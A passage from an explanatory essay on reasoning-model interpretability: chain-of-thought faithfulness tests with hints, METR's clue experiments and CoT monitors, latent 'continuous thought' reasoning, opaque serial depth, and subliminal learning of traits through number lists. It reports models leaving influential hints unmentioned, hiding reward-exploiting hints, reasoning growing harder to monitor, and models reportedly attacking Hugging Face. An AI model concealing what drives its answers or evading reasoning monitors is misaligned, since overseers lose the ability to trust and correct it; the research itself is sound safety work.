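*The pragmatic interpretability trap* calls this approach "quietly broken" and objects to measuring success by whether a chosen score improves. There is good reason to worry about that, because a probe's score shows how well it did on the test examples but not which changes in the model or its users would make it fail. Horswill could list the conditions that each part of Polly depended on. Nobody can yet do that for most probes, and a circuit traced on one prompt doesn't provide such a list either.

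Testing probes on deliberately unfamiliar inputs is the best available substitute, and it is how Nanda's team found the weakness of feature dictionaries. Trying simple methods first is sensible for someone who has to decide now whether to trust a model. But when the more ambitious work succeeds, as in the modular addition studies, it can explain why the network gets its sums right, and researchers can test that explanation by changing the network.

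## Reasoning models: explicit words on top of a network

People can also learn something about a reasoning model without inspecting its network, by reading the chain of thought, the series of intermediate steps it writes before answering. Developers train these models largely by rewarding correct results. The underlying network is still a connectionist system, but the steps are explicit symbols that people can read, edit and give to another model. However, the same unreadable weights produce both the steps and the answer, so the steps may leave out what determined the answer.

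### A ball and five cups

Suppose a ball is under cup 1 in a row of five cups. Someone swaps cups 1 and 4, then 2 and 4, then 2 and 5. A reasoning model can write that the ball is under cup 4, then cup 2, then cup 5. At each step it needs only the last position it wrote and the next swap.

Writing out intermediate steps helps because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. While it processes a token, each layer can use what lower layers computed for earlier tokens, but the top layer's results can reach the bottom layer only through the token the model outputs. The model then adds that token to its input and runs all the layers again. The text therefore works as a memory, and each new token allows more serial computation, in which every step needs the result of the one before.

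*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves a version of this. Without written steps, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only a narrow class of problems, which doesn't include following swaps through a list of any length. If it writes T steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), transformers gain little when the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, and much more when it grows in proportion to the length. For 1,000 swaps, these would be about 10 steps and 1,000 steps. Both papers' theorems concern what a transformer could do with suitable weights, which training may not find.

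Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure how much a model can do between one readable word and the next. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations that doesn't pass through anything readable. An operation can combine at most two numbers, so adding four numbers takes two rounds. A network with one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU units and one output has a depth of at most 9:

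- The first hidden layer adds 2, for a multiplication and the ReLU.
- The second adds 4, for a multiplication, two rounds of addition and the ReLU.
- The output adds 3, for a multiplication and two rounds of addition.

For Google's Gemma 3 models, the upper limit is 4,490 for the 1-billion-weight version and 11,662 for the 27-billion-weight version. A much larger model can therefore do only somewhat more between words, and a long enough calculation still has to go through the text.

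Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect people to understand the model's reasoning text because the model first learned to write by imitating people. Training it to get answers right rewards something different, and could make the text less readable if developers rely much more heavily on this kind of training.

### Hints that go unmentioned

In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models mention what influences their answers. They added six kinds of hints to multiple-choice questions, including a professor's opinion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

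The chains that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity alone does not explain the omissions. More training on correct answers helped only a little before the improvement levelled off. When training led models to exploit hints for reward, their chains mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it accurately states what influenced the answer, as MYCIN's printed rules did.

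Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to that answer, which happened 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the number of weights in use explained little of the difference.

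How often models acknowledged an influential hint also depended on the hint's supposed source. They acknowledged 79.4% of hints attributed to unauthorised access to the answers, 53.9% of those attributed to a professor, and 35.5% of those attributed to the model's own choice in an earlier conversation.

These percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's test and 74.8% in Young's, which used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgment. Young's second judging method, a keyword search backed by a panel of three models, raised one model's rate from 68.3% to 98.9%. Some models may also have changed answers by chance, since any added text can change an answer, and they would then count as unfaithful for not mentioning a hint they never used.

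Comparisons within one study are more reliable. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. The improvement is large, even if neither figure would hold in a different test.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that an explanation that leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. A network does many things in parallel, so any account of it in words must omit something. This is a fair point about terminology, but the hints in these tests changed the answer, and someone trying to predict the model's next answer would need to know about them.

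*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions too, without planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with different reasoning each time. Reasoning models generally did better than others but were still not entirely faithful. Even so, *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treated them as a way to make a model interpretable.

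Newer models can be harder to test this way. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* quotes Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4 used such clues much less often than earlier models, which made the test less informative. The post argues that the method still mostly works.

### When the steps have to be in the text

Anthropic's hints were simple enough for a model to use without writing anything down. If a model has to work out what a hint means, the argument about serial computation suggests that the necessary steps should appear in its text.

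METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) describes a test of this idea. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave three models maths problems that they had failed in all ten earlier attempts, along with a clue to the answer. The answers were whole numbers, so a model that got one right had almost certainly used the clue. One of the 131 clues gave the answer as 4,002 plus the length of a Latin phrase, which has 54 characters, so the answer was 4,056. METR classed a clue as requiring written steps if the model gave the clue's answer a probability of 1% or less when it had to respond immediately.

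Among 21,272 responses to such clues, METR found only three in which the model may have neither shown its steps nor mentioned the clue. This standard is looser than Anthropic's, because a response can pass even if it lies about where the steps came from. For example, if the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", a model could pass by writing that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2, then add 7 and answer 23. When METR required models to admit using the clue, they were unreliable even with complex clues.

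METR also used a second model, which was not shown the clue, to detect from the reasoning whether the first model had used one. The detector caught 99.3% of the cases and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the responses that had used no clue. With these rates, false alarms can outnumber correct detections when the behaviour is rare. If 100 of 100,000 responses used a clue, the detector would catch about 99 and raise about 3,800 false alarms.

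Claude 3.7 Sonnet normally ignored many of the clues over 85% of the time, so METR wrote an unusual prompt to make the models use them. That prompt may also have made the models mention the clues more often. The argument also covers only steps that a model cannot do in a single pass through its layers, and larger models can do more in one pass.

Dhoot's *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* found a similar pattern in 11 models from six families. The models often followed simple hints without acknowledging them. When a hint required computation, they chose the hinted answer hardly more often than they would have without the hint. This fits METR's argument, although a model has nothing to disclose when it ignores a hint.

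Researchers call reasoning monitorable if someone reading it can detect what the model is doing, even if the reasoning leaves things out. In September 2026, OpenAI said the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was substantially less monitorable than that of earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

### Vectors in place of words

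A language model discards information when it chooses a token. The smallest version of GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens to choose from, so one token can carry at most about 16 bits. The model chooses that token using a list of 768 numbers from its top layer, which takes up more than 12,000 bits at 16 bits per number. Latent reasoning feeds this list back into the model instead of choosing a token.

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, describe a method of this kind called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". It works as follows:

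1. The model reads a question, followed by a marker that starts latent reasoning.
2. It takes the list of numbers from its top layer and uses it as the next input, where a token would normally go. This list is a continuous thought.
3. It repeats this a set number of times.
4. A second marker returns it to ordinary text, and it writes the answer.

Hao and colleagues start training with solutions worked out in words. They then replace the first written step with continuous thoughts, then the first two steps, and so on. The model's score depends only on how well it predicts the remaining text, so a continuous thought doesn't have to encode the words it replaced as long as it helps predict that text.

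Hao and colleagues tested the method on puzzles about invented categories. For example, suppose every wumple is both a zorp and a dax, every dax is a yorf, and Rex is a wumple. The model must decide whether Rex is a yorf or a blick. A written solution that starts with "Rex is a zorp" reaches a dead end, because nothing further follows from being a zorp. GPT-2, trained on written solutions, often invented a connection at this point. A continuous thought can represent "zorp" and "dax" together until one of them turns out to be useful. Accuracy improved as the model used more continuous thoughts, and it generated far fewer tokens than it did with written solutions.

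This is good evidence that vectors can help with search, but it comes from a small model and puzzles designed to require search. Training is also awkward because the model must compute each continuous thought before starting the next.

A successor called CODI uses written reasoning differently. It trains a model to answer correctly and to match its internal activity at certain steps to that of a teacher that reasons in words (*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, 2026).

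When a model reasons in continuous thoughts, readers lose the text. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) points out that these thoughts have no inherent translation into words, which explains both their efficiency and the safety concern. An ordinary model with 30 layers goes through at most 30 layers before it has to produce a readable token, but with 1,000 continuous thoughts in a row, the same model could go through 30,000. Researchers would have to recover the steps from internal activity, and circuit tracing gives a satisfying account of only some prompts, even in models that reason in words.

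The loss has practical consequences. In a *Fortune* article about Astra's design, the policy researcher Peter Wildeford notes that reading chains of thought was one of the few ways to piece together how OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026 (Kahn, 2026).

Kahn also reports that part of Astra is a looped transformer, which runs a token through the same block of layers several times before moving on. Studies have found that this design can match a standard transformer while using 50 to 90% less computing power. The extra passes produce no text, but how much of the computation readers miss depends on the number of passes. For example, a 10-layer block that runs four times applies as many layers between words as an ordinary 40-layer network.

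OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning readable. Several critics worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the idea further.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for deciding which steps count as readable, so that developers can calculate a model's opaque serial depth before training it. Steps count only if the model learned to produce them from material that people can understand, such as text or code. The rules also require that developers not add new kinds of output, such as continuous thoughts, or train the model to use words as a code for something else. By this measure, depth has grown slowly in open-weight models, but designs that feed vectors back could increase it enormously.

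By design, the measure doesn't account for how later training changes a model's writing, so a model can have a low depth and still write text that nobody can follow. For example, Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, yet OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor. Keeping the steps in words therefore doesn't ensure that they stay informative.

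New designs do not always lose much transparency. DiffusionGemma produces a passage of text over several rounds instead of one token at a time. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) argues that the model keeps most of the transparency of written reasoning, but warns that later models may not.

### What another model can use

An engineer can also reuse written steps in another model, even one with a completely different network. For example, if a model solves the cup problem by writing down the ball's position after every swap, the engineer can put that method into the other model's instructions. The engineer can also check the method, correct it and explain why it works, so it is design knowledge in the same sense as a good rule in an expert system.

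Developers also use worked solutions as training data. In distillation, they train one model on the outputs of another. Kahn reports that the US government and American companies have accused Chinese companies of copying American models' reasoning steps for distillation. A continuous thought is much harder to reuse because it is a list of numbers with no fixed meaning in another network. Sejnowski and Rosenberg had the same difficulty matching hidden units across different copies of NETtalk.

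But text can also carry things that nobody can read in it. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues discovered what they called subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from data that has nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment:

1. They instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal, such as wolves.
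2. The teacher continued lists of three-digit numbers, and the researchers discarded any output that contained anything else.
3. They trained a student, which started as a copy of the same model, on 10,000 of these lists. The student never saw the instruction about wolves.
4. They put 50 questions to the student, such as what its favourite animal was, and collected 100 answers to each.

Before training, 8.9% of the student model's answers contained "wolf". After training, up to 50.4% did with the model's standard opening instructions. With opening instructions that identified the student as ChatGPT during both training and testing, the figure reached 97.9%, but it fell to about 1% when the same student answered under the standard instructions.

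Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to the teacher and student starting with the same weights. As a simplified example of how this could work, suppose a model's tendency to write a certain number is w₁ + w₂, its tendency to say "wolf" is w₁, and both weights start at 0. Training the teacher to say "wolf" more often raises its w₁ to 1, which also raises its tendency to write the number to 1. The student trains only to match the teacher's tendency to write the number. Gradient descent changes both of the student's weights equally and stops when each is 0.5. The student then writes the number as often as the teacher, and its tendency to say "wolf" has also risen to 0.5. If that tendency depended on a third weight instead, the same training would not affect it.

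Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found a similar mechanism in real models. Instructing the teacher to love an animal shifts its internal activity in roughly one direction, and training the student on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activity in nearly the same direction. When they removed this direction from the teacher's activity while it wrote the numbers, the trait barely transferred. A direction taken from one model did not help predict the numbers written by a model from another family, which may explain why the effect is weak between different models.

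It is not always absent, though. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, compared many pairs of small models. They checked whether each student became more likely to name the animal than every control student, which had trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. Some of their results were:

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students (percentage points) |
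|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, training text in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

Even the smaller figures are larger than chance would explain, so the effect doesn't strictly require a shared starting network. A shared starting network isn't enough for a strong effect either, since the gain fell from 35.3 to 6.0 points when only the order of the training text differed.

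Researchers still disagree about when the effect occurs. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all the student's weights instead of a small add-on (LoRA), but Tang and colleagues found it after training all the weights of a small model. They also replaced the teacher's lists with random ones in which each number appeared about as often as before, and in one family of models 40 to 92% of the effect remained. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which merely shuffling the numbers destroyed the effect.

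Abilities can pass between models in this way too. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a student model's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to as much as 59.8% after it trained on unrelated data. The paper found no written instruction that worked as well.

The numbers clearly transfer something, but not design knowledge that people can use. An engineer who reads "412, 533, 654" cannot find a method for counting letters in it, check whether the method is sound or adapt it to another task. The numbers work mainly on close copies of the teacher, and they may pass on traits that nobody intended. Engineers can use the research on the effect, however, which suggests keeping track of which model wrote their training data and, when they don't trust that model, starting the student from a different one. According to Tang and colleagues' results, this would greatly reduce the risk but not remove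 it.
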